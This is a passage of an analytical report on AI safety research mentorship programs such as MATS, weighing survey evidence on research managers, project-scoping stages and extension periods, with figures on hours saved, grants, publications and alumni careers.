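Suppose a scholar values research management at $1,000, the mentor could provide half of this, and there is a one in four chance that the mentor would agree. Without the manager, the scholar loses $875 on average. If the mentor were certain to agree, the loss would still be $500. The manager makes the scholar worse off only if the mentor would have given better help and was likely to give it. For example, if the mentor were certain to agree and could provide 120% of the value, the scholar would be $200 better off without the manager.

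About 7% of scholars, or four people, said their mentor probably or certainly would have supported them better. MATS counts these as cases in which research management reduced the value scholars received. That follows only if having a manager kept the mentor from stepping in. A scholar can still ask the mentor for more time, and then loses only the time spent in meetings with the manager.

All 14 mentors said they could have provided some of the value that research managers did, but none said they could have provided nearly all of it. Eight said they probably would not have spent the time, five said they probably would have, and one said they almost certainly would have. Similarly, 55% of the summer scholars had thought their mentors would probably or definitely refuse.

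The split among mentors also indicates that managers could save time for just six of them, who would have done the work themselves only if their scholars had asked. The other eight would probably not have done it, so managers gave their scholars help they would otherwise have gone without, and the mentors' workload stayed about the same.

MATS argues that many scholars would not have asked their mentors for help, because they worry about how a request will look to the person who evaluates them. This is a strong reply, since the survey question assumes that the scholar asks and so overestimates how much help mentors would have given. The argument is weaker for the problems that scholars most want to hide, since the research manager may report to the person who evaluates them.

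MATS also points out that some mentors work remotely. A manager in the office can see how a scholar is doing and tell a mentor who otherwise follows the project only through calls. A mentor who is willing to help with planning may also do more good by spending that time on research. Both points are plausible, but the second depends on the value of the mentor's research, which can't be measured by surveying scholars. MATS also expected research management to let mentors take on more scholars if the program had more funding, and we can partly check this against the figures for mentors' hours.

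### Why the hours and the percentages disagree

The main phase had about 400 working hours (ten weeks of 40 hours). The median reported gain in productive time was 10 hours, or 2.5% of the phase, but the median reported gain in accomplishments was 10%, which would normally take 40 extra hours. The two medians may come from different scholars, but the means differ in the same way. The mean gain in productive time was 21 hours, about 5% of the phase, while the mean gain in accomplishments was 14%. MATS describes the two questions as functionally similar, so the gap needs an explanation.

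Part of the gap may arise because scholars have fewer than 40 productive hours a week. The coaching review that supplied the questions, *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review* (Bye, 2020), reports that clients estimated an average of 97 productive hours a month before they started coaching, or about 22 a week. At that rate a scholar has about 220 productive hours in ten weeks, so the median gain of 10 hours is an increase of 4.5%, and the mean gain of 21 hours is an increase of between 9% and 10%. This closes just under half of the gap for the means and a little over a quarter of it for the medians.

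Scholars can also get more done without working more hours. Ines, the invented scholar who planned to relabel 400 responses by hand, had no extra productive hours after her mentor told her not to bother, but she saved most of a week, which is close to 10% of the main phase. One such decision would be enough to produce the median answer. Bye thinks most of her effect comes from helping clients set priorities, and clients named this benefit more than twice as often as working more.

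Another possible explanation is that scholars gave rough guesses. The median answers were $1,000, 10% and 10 hours, all round numbers that come easily to someone who thinks the meetings helped somewhat. If many scholars answered this way, the difference between 2.5% and 10% is weak evidence of what happened to their work. The answers would still show that most scholars saw a modest benefit, but not whether the true figure was nearer 3% or 15%.

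Scholars also may not have subtracted the time they spent with the manager. At ERA, managers met each scholar for an hour a week. Over ten weeks that adds up to ten hours, as much as the median MATS scholar gained. If MATS meetings took as long and scholars did not subtract them, the median scholar gained no net working time, and the benefit would have to come entirely from better decisions.

The mentors' numbers are more consistent with each other. The question was about what they accomplished during MATS, so they probably had their mentoring in mind more than their whole job. A mentor who spends two hours a week on each of three scholars does 60 hours of mentoring over ten weeks. The median gain of 4 hours is 7% of that and the mean gain of 8.9 hours is 15%, compared with the 10% and 12% that mentors reported. As a share of a full 400-hour phase, the median gain would be only 1%.

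MATS also estimated the value of an hour of productive time to people who had gained any. The average was $690 for mentors and $160 for scholars, whose stipend that winter was $30 an hour. These figures are too high. As MATS notes, some people named a grant despite reporting no extra hours, so the grants also reflect other benefits. Dividing the whole grant by the hours gained counts those benefits as part of the value of the hours. The scholars' figure also depends on the method of averaging, since dividing all scholars' grant equivalents by all their hours gives only $80.

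### How many more scholars the saved hours could support

The mentors' 130 hours over ten weeks come to 13 hours a week for the whole group. The median scholar that winter used two hours of a mentor's time a week, so 13 hours would be enough for six or seven more scholars, about a tenth of the cohort. This assumes mentors spent all of that time on mentoring, but nearly all of them also had their own research to do.

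It also assumes that mentors can pool their hours, which they can't. Half of the mentors gained at most 4 hours, or 24 minutes a week. Supervising one more scholar for two hours a week takes 20 hours over the main phase. At most six mentors can have gained that much, and only if the other nine averaged about one hour each. If the gains were spread more evenly, fewer mentors would have room for another scholar, and perhaps none would.

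The result looks better if each scholar needs less time. *What I like about MATS and research management* gives a default of 30 minutes a week per scholar, so 24 minutes would be most of the time a mentor needs to take on another. But mentors who spend so little time with each scholar have little work to hand over, so they probably would not have gained the 24 minutes.

Managers can also increase the demands on a mentor's time, because they sometimes find that scholars need more of it. One mentor learned from the research manager that scholars wanted individual meetings, and replaced the group meetings with them. The mentor estimated that this made the meetings 25 to 50% better, but for a stream of three scholars, it could increase the mentor's meeting time from one hour a week to three.

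The scholars' total of 1,200 hours is about nine times the mentors' total. On these figures, research management in winter 2023-24 mostly gave scholars extra support and can have done little to increase the number of scholars per mentor. Funding and admissions would have limited any increase that winter anyway, but even with unlimited funding, 24 minutes a week is too little time for a mentor to take on another scholar.

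Fifteen mentors valued research management at a total of $88,000, and 56 scholars valued it at a total of $95,810. MATS suggests that mentors gave higher figures per person because they earn more or value their productivity more highly. Mentors may also have valued something other than time, such as hearing about a problem in week three rather than week eight. Early warning could be worth several thousand dollars to a mentor who depends on the scholar's results, even if it saved the mentor no time.

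The staff time required is harder to establish, but figures from ERA allow a rough estimate. Its managers spent an hour and a half a week preparing for and holding a meeting with each scholar, and up to three more hours on comments, discussions and chance conversations. Over ten weeks, that makes 15 to 45 hours per scholar. If MATS managers worked at the same rate, they spent 840 to 2,520 hours on 56 scholars, while scholars and mentors together reported gaining 1,330 hours. The hours spent and gained are therefore roughly equal. The managers' time was well spent if a researcher's hour is worth much more than a manager's, or if the better decisions are worth more than the hours. At face value, the combined grant equivalents come to between $73 and $219 per hour of staff time.

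### How far to trust the answers

All of these benefits are people's own estimates of how a program would have gone without part of it, which nobody can observe. The wording of the questions may also have raised the estimates, since asking how many more productive hours someone had suggests that there were some. Bye asked clients a similar question, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100 hours a month. When she instead subtracted the hours each client reported before coaching from the hours they reported afterwards, the range was −40 to 130. Some clients had become less productive, for unknown reasons, but none attributed a loss of hours to the coaching.

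Bye's averages from the two methods were close, at 25 and 28 hours a month, which somewhat supports using the direct question. But she compared the methods on only 24 people. Clients also usually start coaching when things are going badly and might have recovered without it, and Bye had no comparison group because she took every client she thought she could help. MATS had almost no comparison group either, since only four or five of the scholars who answered had never met a manager, and they may have stayed away because they needed no help.

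MATS was also evaluating its own service. Fifty of the 63 scholars applied to stay for the extension, and MATS decided who could. Scholars who doubted that MATS would keep their answers separate from that decision had a reason to answer favorably, and so did those who liked their manager. Mentors had less reason to do so, although they too might have wanted to return.

Nonresponse is a smaller problem here than in many surveys. If all seven scholars who did not respond had gained nothing, the means would fall from 21 hours to 19 and from $1,711 to $1,521. Among Bye's clients, the response rate fell from 81% for those who started in 2018 to 43% for those who started in 2020, so her averages could be much further off.

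Her review also shows that a few large answers can greatly raise a mean. Between 2019 and 2020, the average grant equivalent of four coaching sessions rose by 351%, to $6,857, while the median rose by 25%, to about $1,000. One client had answered $100,000. The average amount clients said they would have paid themselves was only $774, much closer to the median than to the mean. For MATS, too, the median of $1,000 is the safer guide to what research management was worth to a typical scholar. The mentors' mean of $5,900 needs particular care. Eight of the 15 mentors named $3,000 or less, so the other seven must have averaged more than $9,000.

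Measures that did not depend on scholars' opinions of the managers changed little between summer and winter. Research plans scored an average of 74 out of 100 in summer and a median of 76 in winter. In both cohorts, final talks averaged 86, and mentors' enthusiasm for their scholars' continued work averaged 8.1 out of 10. These measures are crude, since graders and mentors may adjust their standards to the people they are judging. Both cohorts also had staff to help them, so the scores can't show how much either service helped compared with no support. But they give no sign that research management produced better work than Scholar Support had.

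MATS could have learned more by randomly assigning some streams a manager from the first week and others only from the fifth. Graders who did not know which streams had managers from the start could then have compared the research plans that scholars submit halfway through. With about 20 mentors, the test would have detected only a large effect, and some scholars would have had to wait for help. MATS would still have learned more about the size of the benefit than it would from another question about productive hours.

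Alumni looking back after more time credit research management with a modest role. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 alumni of its first eight programs what had made the difference for them. Thirteen named one-to-one support from MATS staff, compared with 32 who named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Participation was voluntary, and some respondents had attended before MATS had research managers. One-to-one support can also contribute to the other benefits, for instance when a manager helps a scholar finish a paper that strengthens their résumé.

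### The wish for more research experience

When MATS asked mentors which skills their managers should develop, six of 15 (40%) wanted them to have more research experience. Some scholars at ERA also saw the managers' lack of seniority as a drawback. Most of them found technical discussions with mentors considerably more valuable than those with managers, but most still got something out of talking to managers, and for a few, the manager's knowledge of the field changed the direction of the project. A manager who has done research can see that an experiment is unlikely to work, not just that it is late.

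Other complaints were not about research. One MATS mentor had to contact the people running the extension directly because the manager could not answer a scholar's questions about applying. Another wanted the manager to ask for feedback on the scholars more often. A mentor who had no manager expected that one would be better than they were at working out why someone was unproductive or talking through personal conflicts, skills that years of research do not necessarily teach.

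MATS planned to hire three or four more research managers for summer 2024 and to make research experience a key factor in choosing them. ERA was not sure that more senior people would have wanted the job. Candidates with enough experience to satisfy the mentors could often work as researchers themselves, so a program that requires that experience has to persuade them that managing other people's projects is a better use of their time.

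## Project-scoping stages and written milestones

Programs also try to save mentor time by deciding early what each scholar will work on. A scholar who spends the first three of ten weekly meetings choosing a question has only seven left for the research. Some programs have the mentor supply the project. Others make scholars compete in a trial stage, or ask them to write a plan that other people review.

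Streams at MATS differ in who picks the project. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS found that mentors most often shaped it together with their scholars. One scholar had trouble with both of their mentors. The scholar realized too late that one mentor wanted them to write code and not take on the larger questions. The other mentor left the direction so open that the scholar worked mostly alone.

### Projects that mentors supply

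SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a part-time, remote program, fixes its projects well before scholars start. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 three-month projects. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentors had to apply by December 5, and scholar applications opened on December 17, after SPAR had chosen its mentors. Research began on February 16, at least ten weeks after the mentors had applied.

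The standard a proposal has to meet depends partly on who makes it. SPAR's published rules for mentors let senior graduate students, postdocs, academics and technical staff at AI companies propose any AI safety project. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to stay close to their own research, and anyone else needs clear credentials for leading the project. Mentors choose their own scholars, and SPAR requires regular written reports to keep the work moving, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*. Groups may still have to plan their work. In an earlier round, they defined their plan and objectives at the start and owed a midterm report, a final report and a poster, according to SPAR's *Program Overview*.

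Pivotal used to choose scholars first and then find them mentors. Since its nine-week program in summer 2025, applicants have applied to particular mentors, which Pivotal expected would give scholars well-scoped projects from the start. Applicants can still ask Pivotal to find them a mentor. By 2026, Pivotal was also giving shortlisted applicants a mentor-specific work task, and its research managers were helping to scope projects during the program.

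Scholars have more say in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where mentors pitch ideas and scholars choose one and shape it with the mentor. The program now lasts four months, down from six for the first cohort. Anthropic scheduled a separate process for that cohort in March 2025 to select projects and match scholars with mentors.

LASR Labs, a London program in which teams of three or four write a paper, sets aside a week for choosing projects. In week 0, scholars study and criticize a handful of projects with help from the staff. They then state their preferences, and LASR Labs matches them into teams, which have 12 weeks to write and submit the paper. LASR Labs described its 2024 program as 12 weeks long, with the first week spent evaluating about 12 projects, which left 11 weeks for research. The program that starts in January 2027 is a week longer, so choosing projects no longer reduces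 the time for research.

Mentors can misjudge how much work fits into a program. At MATS, many more winter mentors expected the program to advance their own research agenda than later reported that it had. MATS thinks this was mainly because first-time mentors expected more than anyone could do in ten weeks. A senior researcher's project can therefore be worth doing but too big for the program. A research manager who has watched earlier cohorts run out of time may notice the problem sooner than a new mentor.

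### Neel Nanda's training phase

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, chooses his scholars by having them do research. For the winter 2023-24 cohort, applicants spent about 10 hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem in his field and showed him their progress. He admitted 30 of them to a remote training phase in late 2023.

The training phase lasted about five weeks. For the first three, Nanda did research live in front of the participants, brainstormed open problems with them and lectured on core techniques. The participants also read papers in groups, debated questions such as whether mechanistic interpretability is useful, and worked on research challenges together, often programming in pairs. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs. Nanda chose ten people for the main phase, based mainly on their sprints, and the accepted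 pairs continued their sprint projects.

These scholars therefore started the main phase with a partner, a question and two weeks of results. Nanda had also seen how they worked, which a mentor normally learns in the first few meetings.

MATS paid 24 participants $4,800 each for this preparation, and 15 others took part without a stipend because there was no money for them. The stipends totaled $115,200, or about $11,500 for each scholar who advanced. A scholar's stipend for the whole main phase was about $12,000 (400 hours at $30), so choosing and preparing Nanda's scholars this way nearly doubled the stipend cost per scholar.

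However, that money also benefited people who did not advance. Another 14 people audited the training phase knowing that they could not advance, and MATS takes their interest as a sign that the training was worthwhile in itself. As far as MATS knows, none of the auditors finished a sprint, so their interest is better evidence for the value of the lectures and reading groups than for the value of the sprint. Jay Bailey, a participant in an earlier round, was not selected but said the training helped him decide whether to pursue the field.

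Nanda has kept most of this process. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (Nanda) sets out the plan for winter 2026 and calls the five weeks an exploration phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announces the same arrangement for the following summer.

| | Winter 2023-24 | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial stage | Late 2023 | September 29 to October 31, 2025 | February 2 to March 6, 2026 |
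| Places in the trial | 30 | About 32 | About 32 |
| Places in the main phase | 10 | About 8 | About 8 |
| Main phase | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |

The application task now takes about 12 hours, with a limit of 20. The first three weeks of exploration are part-time and less structured than in 2023. Participants decide how to divide their time among learning skills, reading, talks and small projects lasting several days. The two-week sprint is full-time. In the main phase, Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or six hours in total for eight scholars.

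In 2026, the gap between the sprint and the main phase is about nine weeks for the winter round and twelve for the summer round. Scholars can use this time to arrange leave from a job or keep reading, but other researchers could publish the same result first.

The median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who did not advance with Nanda found other mentors at MATS through taking part. Nanda acknowledges that some participants find the competition very stressful, that most events take place in the early evening in Britain, which is inconvenient for people in Asia, and that more than 30 participants share one mentor.

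A sprint tests the project as well as the people, but it favors questions that can produce results in two weeks. A pair that needs a month to collect data will look worse than one whose first experiment happens to work. With roughly four places for 16 pairs, some winners will probably have been lucky, and their projects may prove less promising in the main phase.

### The MATS research plan

The research plan that MATS scholars submitted halfway through the winter 2023-24 main phase had three parts, which ten alumni graded:

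| Part | What the scholar explains | Points available | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Which risk from AI motivates the research | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | How the research could reduce that risk | 40 | 32 |
| Activities and outputs | What the scholar will do and produce | 40 | 32 |

Ines, the invented scholar from the account of the 2023 pilot, might describe the threat that people who rely on a language model's advice get wrong answers because the model switches to their view when they disagree. Her theory of change could be that a reliable test would let developers find and correct the problem before release. She would then list the models she plans to test, the number of responses she will grade, and a deadline for each step. MATS asked for projects that followed the SMART principles, which call for goals that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant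 and time-bound.

Scholars could earn 60 of the 100 points for explaining why the project mattered and 40 for the planned work. A scholar with full marks for the first part and half marks for the second would have scored 80, above the median of 76. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to teach scholars to think about strategy, but it is less useful for predicting whether a project will finish on time.

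The plan also came too late to keep the choice of project out of mentor meetings, since half of them had already taken place. MATS moved the plan a little earlier the next summer. Scholars wrote it about one month into a ten-week main phase, according to MATS's *Program Overview*. A plan at that stage can still improve the second half of a project, and it gives scholars a reason to consider whether the project is worth finishing.

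The winter plan was probably most useful for raising money. MATS designed it around the application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks. One of the fund's grantmakers also held a workshop on how the fund makes decisions. Many scholars reused parts of their plans. Of the 42 who applied to the fund for money to continue after the main phase, 30 succeeded. At the start of the program, 69% of scholars felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident.

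Most of the cohort applied for a grant, so much of the time they spent on the plan would have gone into an application anyway. But a plan with two audiences also gives scholars a reason to choose a project that is easy to defend on paper. MATS occasionally used the grades to decide who could stay for the extension, which adds to that pressure. The graders were alumni and knew what MATS expected, but an alumnus who had studied one area of AI safety might miss a technical flaw in a plan from another.

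Research managers helped scholars with the plan through a workshop, office hours, and their regular meetings. One manager encouraged a scholar to think about the theory of change and the larger reasons for their research. A mentor who thought research management had improved meetings by 1% to 25% explained that scholars sometimes arrived with a sensible plan for the rest of the program. This supports the idea that planning outside mentor meetings improves those meetings, though the mentor was describing a research manager's work, not the graded assignment.

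The main phase ended with a second assignment, a 10-minute talk at a two-day symposium. Attendees graded the talks, giving up to 50 points for what the scholar had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. Each talk received at least four evaluations, and the average was 15. The graders included other scholars, alumni, staff and local researchers, so each talk got a wider range of opinions than a research plan did. This feedback came too late to change the main-phase project, but MATS also held weekly sessions of short talks, where scholars could hear objections in time to act on them.

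### Projects that scholars propose

ERA's *About the Fellowship* explains that staff develop project ideas with scholars after making them offers, then match the scholars with mentors. Scholars can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final match, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The program now lasts ten weeks. In an earlier eight-week version, ERA asked scholars for a research abstract, including a theory of change, by the end of the first week. Scholars could therefore get feedback much earlier than under the MATS plan, but they had only a week to find out whether the idea was good.

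ERA's arrangement suits people who have their own research question but no mentor in mind. In 2025, Pivotal recommended that applicants who wanted to be matched also apply to ERA. The arrangement also requires more of the research manager, who has to understand the project well enough to know whose expertise it needs.

Apart Research combines a trial with a written proposal. Teams that do well in one of its hackathons can join a further program. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, these teams spend about two weeks turning their entry into a blog post, then develop a research proposal. A team can discover at either stage that it does not want to continue, before committing months to the project.

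| Program | Length | Who proposes the project | How it is settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanda's stream | 5 weeks online, then 12 in person | Pairs of scholars | Nanda selects pairs after the sprint |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Supervisors and staff | Scholars state preferences, and staff form teams |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Mentors | SPAR accepts mentors before scholars apply |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Mostly mentors | Scholars apply to a mentor, then refine the project |
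| ERA | 10 weeks | Scholars, with help from staff | Staff help with scope and choose the mentor |
| Anthropic | 4 months | Mentors | Scholars choose from the mentors' ideas |

Programs give applicants far less detail about how a project can end than about how scholars get one. LASR Labs, ERA and Anthropic all explain how projects are assigned or chosen, but set out no rule for dropping one. MATS scholars rated their own research taste on a scale where 3 out of 10 meant they were not often confident about when to abandon one direction for another. Nanda lists moving away from dead ends as one of the decisions he helps scholars make. So a mentor who settled the project in advance may still have to spend meetings deciding whether to keep it.

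### When a week of scoping is worth it

A week spent choosing a project is a week not spent on it. If the value of the work grows in proportion to the time spent, scoping pays for itself when it makes each remaining week more valuable by at least this much:

> required improvement = weeks of scoping / weeks remaining

For LASR Labs, this is 1/12, or about 8%. For one week of a nine-week program it is 12.5%, and for two weeks of a ten-week program it is 25%. The actual requirement could be higher, because a team can fall just short of finishing its paper, so the last week of a project may matter more than the average week.

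An 8% improvement seems easy to achieve if, as LASR Labs argues, equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance. But LASR Labs also says that learning to recognize promising projects often takes many years, and its scholars have a week. The staff and supervisors have already removed the weak projects, which limits both the harm of a bad choice and the benefit of a good one. The strongest reason for week 0 may be that it gives scholars practice at choosing projects, which they will later have to do without a prepared list.

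A trial held before the main phase takes no time from it, but the people who don't advance still have to do the work. If 24 of Nanda's 32 participants don't advance, they together spend 1,920 hours on full-time sprints, half of the 3,840 hours that the other eight then spend in a 12-week main phase. Most participants rate this time as well spent, and without those ratings the ratio would be hard to defend.

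MATS also had trouble fitting preparation into the main phase. In winter 2023-24 it replaced its usual training before the program with seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, except for Nanda's scholars, who had their own training. The median scholar attended four of the seven, and more than half would have preferred fewer. One scholar found it much harder to give up half a day once deadlines approached, and would have preferred more of the discussions at the beginning.

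Settling a project early also makes it harder to abandon. SPAR's mentors commit to an idea more than two months before work starts, and Nanda's pairs have already put two weeks into theirs. A MATS scholar who had won a grant with the research plan might have hesitated to tell the funder that the idea was wrong. A program could reduce this problem by setting a date, perhaps at the end of the third week, when the mentor and scholar must decide whether to continue. Scholars could then propose stopping without appearing to have failed.

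### Whether scoping improves the research

Nobody appears to have published a study that compared scholars who went through a scoping stage with similar scholars who did not. The evidence for scoping is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from programs describing their own work.

The most relevant finding is that the number of MATS scholars who saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety rose during the summer 2023 program and fell during the winter program. MATS suggests that winter scholars concentrated on a publishable project instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they could not publish. Better scoping could have caused this, and MATS had revised the research plan between the cohorts. But the winter program was also two weeks longer and had different scholars, and more than 60% of them still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the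 end.

The grant results are also hard to interpret. MATS credits the research plan and its workshops with making scholars better at writing proposals, and the rise in confidence fits this. But the 71% figure would be more informative alongside the success rate for comparable applicants who had not written a plan.

Nanda reports that all his recent main-phase scholars have published a paper at a leading machine learning conference. He chose them after a 12-hour application task and a two-week sprint, so they might have published anyway, and they also had him as a supervisor. In summer 2025 he helped eight to ten people who had not advanced past the sprint turn their sprint projects into papers, so some projects were strong enough to become papers even though the people who did them were not selected.

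## Extension periods after the main program

Ten weeks is usually enough time to start a research project but not to finish a paper about it. Almost all the scholars who stayed on after the winter 2023-24 main phase told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum and were far from having publishable results. An extension gives scholars several more months, during which mentors expect them to work more independently.

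Scholars said they used the main phase to learn how people in the field think and to start a project, and the extension to finish the experiments and write them up. One of them, Sara Price, called the extension "actually the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more room to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

An extension also lets a program select participants twice. The program admits them based on an application, observes their work for ten weeks, and then funds more months only for those it wants to keep. A single six-month program would have to commit the money before seeing any of their research.

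### Who got into the spring 2024 extension

MATS has described its extension from April 1 to July 25, 2024 in more detail than any other. The extension added about 16 weeks to the ten-week main program. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied, up from 25 or 26 (its reports differ) the previous autumn. Acceptance again depended on mentors' endorsements, research plan grades and outside funding, which usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or the foundation Open Philanthropy.

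Admission to the extension may have depended mostly on funding. Besides the 30 scholars with a grant from the fund, five had arrived with grants they could use for the extension, according to MATS. That made 35 scholars with funding, and MATS accepted 36. The two groups may not overlap completely, since some accepted scholars could have had money from elsewhere and some with grants could have been turned down. But if the groups were nearly the same, outside grantmakers did much of the choosing. MATS saw this as an advantage because funders' decisions gave it an external opinion of the research.

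MATS imposed almost no structure on the extension. Scholars could start late, and their main fixed dates were conference deadlines. The deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was May 22, just over seven weeks after the official start. Nobody dropped out. When MATS asked scholars to compare their output with their original goals, equal numbers said it was below, at and above expectations.

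More extension scholars worked remotely than MATS had planned. In its winter report, MATS expected 56% of them to work in London, 11% in Berkeley and the rest remotely. According to the later report, 45% worked in London, 11% in Berkeley and 45% remotely, so about four people who had planned to come to London worked elsewhere. Remote scholars mostly cited visas and personal reasons. Of those who signed up for the London office, 17% spent little or no time there.

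### Why managers mattered more when mentors stepped back

In spring 2024, MATS offered research management to every extension scholar by default, after an experiment with a single mentor the previous autumn. The London team grew to two full-time managers. They were more involved in projects than before, mainly through weekly meetings and help with conference papers, and worked more closely with mentors. MATS concluded that managers were more helpful in the extension than in the main phase, largely because mentors were less involved and scholars had to be more independent.

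The mentor's absence makes the manager harder to replace, but that alone can't explain much of the difference. In the earlier example, a scholar who valued research management at $1,000 would lose $875 without a manager. If the mentor became too busy to help at all, the loss would rise to $1,000, or 14% more. The increase is small because mentors were already unlikely to do the manager's work in the main phase.

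If managers were much more useful in the extension, their work itself probably became more valuable. A weekly mentor meeting gives a scholar an implicit deadline. When the mentor starts meeting the scholar only once every three weeks, the manager's meeting may be the only regular appointment left. The research also changes. Early in a project, the hard questions are about direction, and a manager may have little to offer on those. Later, the scholar has to complete experiments, coordinate with coauthors and submit a paper, and an organized person can help with these tasks without being an expert in the field.

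Suppose Ines, the invented scholar from the earlier examples, wants to submit a paper by May 22. Her mentor now sees her every third Wednesday. In early April, her manager works backwards with her from the deadline. The mentor needs a week to comment on a draft and Ines needs a week to respond, so the draft has to be ready by May 8 and the experiments by about May 1. That leaves less than four weeks for the three experiments she has planned. The manager can see that there isn't time for all three but can't tell which one to drop, so Ines asks her mentor at their next meeting. If she had discovered the problem in May, the mentor might not have been available until after the deadline.

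MATS gives no ratings showing how much more helpful managers were. Its end-of-extension survey had 16 responses, mostly from scholars in the London office, where its expanded management team worked. The report's main author, Henning Bartsch, is a research manager in London and leads the extension, according to his MATS staff profile, *Henning Bartsch*. He knew the scholars well, but he was judging a service that he and his colleagues provide. Mentors' absence was also one of several changes since the winter, as the managers had gained experience and the extension excluded scholars whom MATS had turned down.

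Still, scholars' comments fit the explanation. They valued managers for accountability, project management, emotional support and better meetings with mentors, and some also valued help with refining technical ideas. Other scholars were so independent that they needed little from a manager. When MATS asked alumni for advice to future extension scholars, their suggestions included planning for a mentor who might be absent and discussing early how much support to expect.

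The extension may also have made it easier for scholars to be candid with their managers. Admitting to two weeks without progress no longer put their place in the extension at risk, although their mentor might still have to write a reference. This advantage may have shrunk since then, because MATS now also selects scholars for further extensions.

### What scholars published and where they went

About five months after the extension, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the scholars. It reports that around 75% of extension scholars had published their research in some form, such as a conference paper, blog post or codebase.

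The report gives two conflicting figures for how many scholars had a paper accepted. Its summary gives 57% of those who published something, or about 43% of all scholars, while a later passage gives around 57% of the total cohort. If these rates apply to all 36 scholars, about 15 had a paper accepted by the first figure and about 20 or 21 by the second. The published figures aren't enough to confirm either total, so the safest estimate is between two fifths and three fifths of scholars.

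The report also gives two percentages for jobs. The numbers of people below are calculated from these percentages, assuming they refer to the 18 scholars in the follow-up.

| Situation in December 2024 | Summary | Later passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent research | 33% (6 people) | 33% (6) |
| PhD | 22% (4) | 22% (4) |
| Job at an organization | 6% (1), "technical safety orgs" | About 17% (3), "established orgs" |
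| Learning skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% (1) | Not given |
| Co-founded a safety organization | 1 person | 1 person |
| No paid position | 17% (3) | 17% (3) |

Both figures may be right. The categories in the summary add up to 16 people. They add up to 18 with three people at established organizations instead of one, and with the person learning skills in industry included. The summary figure may therefore cover only technical safety organizations, and the later figure any established employer. One scholar had taken a technical role that did not involve safety at a frontier lab, a company developing the most advanced AI models.

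Of the respondents, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some work related to it. But only 18 of the 36 people in the cohort answered the follow-up. The share of the whole cohort working full-time on safety could be as low as 31%, if none of the others were, or as high as 81%, if all of them were. The share with no paid position could likewise be between 8% and 58%. These bounds are extremes, but with ranges this wide, the survey establishes little about the cohort as a whole.

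MATS says most scholars had aimed to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of a scholar who had this plan and carried it out, and several tried and failed. Other plans worked out better. Two people started or continued a PhD that had been their first choice, one co-founded Decode Research, and one got a job at a safety organization and credited MATS with it. MATS could compare plans with outcomes only where it had both, and a few months is a short time to find a competitive job.

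The mentors had been more optimistic about jobs. Halfway through the main phase, MATS asked them what each scholar could achieve within a year if the scholar wanted to. Of the 56 scholars evaluated, mentors thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 23 (41%) could get an offer from a safety team at an AI lab. The follow-up came about ten months later and covered fewer people, so it isn't a fair test of either prediction. But scholars had come much closer to the mentors' expectations for papers than for jobs. This may be because mentors can judge research ability well but can't predict how many positions will be open or how many other good people will apply.

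### What scholars found wrong

MATS found that research managers were available and approachable, but that junior scholars who had rarely worked under a manager were unsure what to ask for. Other scholars wanted managers to contact them more often, so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". A manager who waits for requests repeats the weakness of Scholar Support, even if meetings are scheduled. MATS proposed a clear list of what managers offer, with examples of typical uses, and more explicit direction for scholars who need it.

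Project management was a related weakness. Scholars tended to concentrate on the hands-on research, and MATS thought many would have benefited from setting milestones and planning around conference deadlines. It suggested adding soft deadlines, formal events at the start and end of the extension, and regular meetings where the whole cohort could share progress. But scholars also liked having fewer events and commitments than in the main phase, so MATS proposed keeping any added structure light.

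Career planning was a more serious problem. Managers sometimes encouraged scholars to think about their next job, but MATS had no deliberate process for it. At the end of the extension, scholars rated their certainty about their plans at a median of 6.5 out of 10, and at least 60% worried about meeting the experience requirements for technical jobs. Some mentioned job advertisements that required three to five years of engineering work.

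MATS called the three alumni's unemployment a partial failure in how it prepared people to leave. It said common causes were a lack of backup plans, difficulty moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in technical skill. In response, it proposed regular career coaching, help with applications, and early identification of scholars at risk, such as those with visa problems or only one plan. Coaching can help someone with a narrow plan find another option, but it can't create more jobs, and MATS thought there were fewer safety positions than researchers who wanted them.

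Remote scholars wanted more contact with the rest of the cohort. They asked for group discussions, technical exchanges and introductions, and some scholars said they felt isolated without the collaborative atmosphere of the main phase. Most survey responses came from people in London, so the survey may understate this problem. MATS planned to support remote scholars better and considered setting up peer groups, partly because its staff had limited time.

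Several new scholars were extending a former scholar's research but did not meet that person until later. MATS estimates that an earlier introduction could have saved several weeks. It thought a manager could introduce their own past and present scholars to each other, but that nobody could easily do this across whole cohorts. It also said mentors should know who had worked on the same question before.

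Scholars often had to solve problems of research method or machine learning implementation by trial and error. Some accepted this as part of research, while others wanted technical mentoring or someone to program with. MATS had noticed much the same gap in summer 2023. A research manager with coding experience could provide some of this help, but debugging would leave less time for planning and career support, and MATS was already asking for more management capacity in both areas.

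### Longer and larger extensions by 2026

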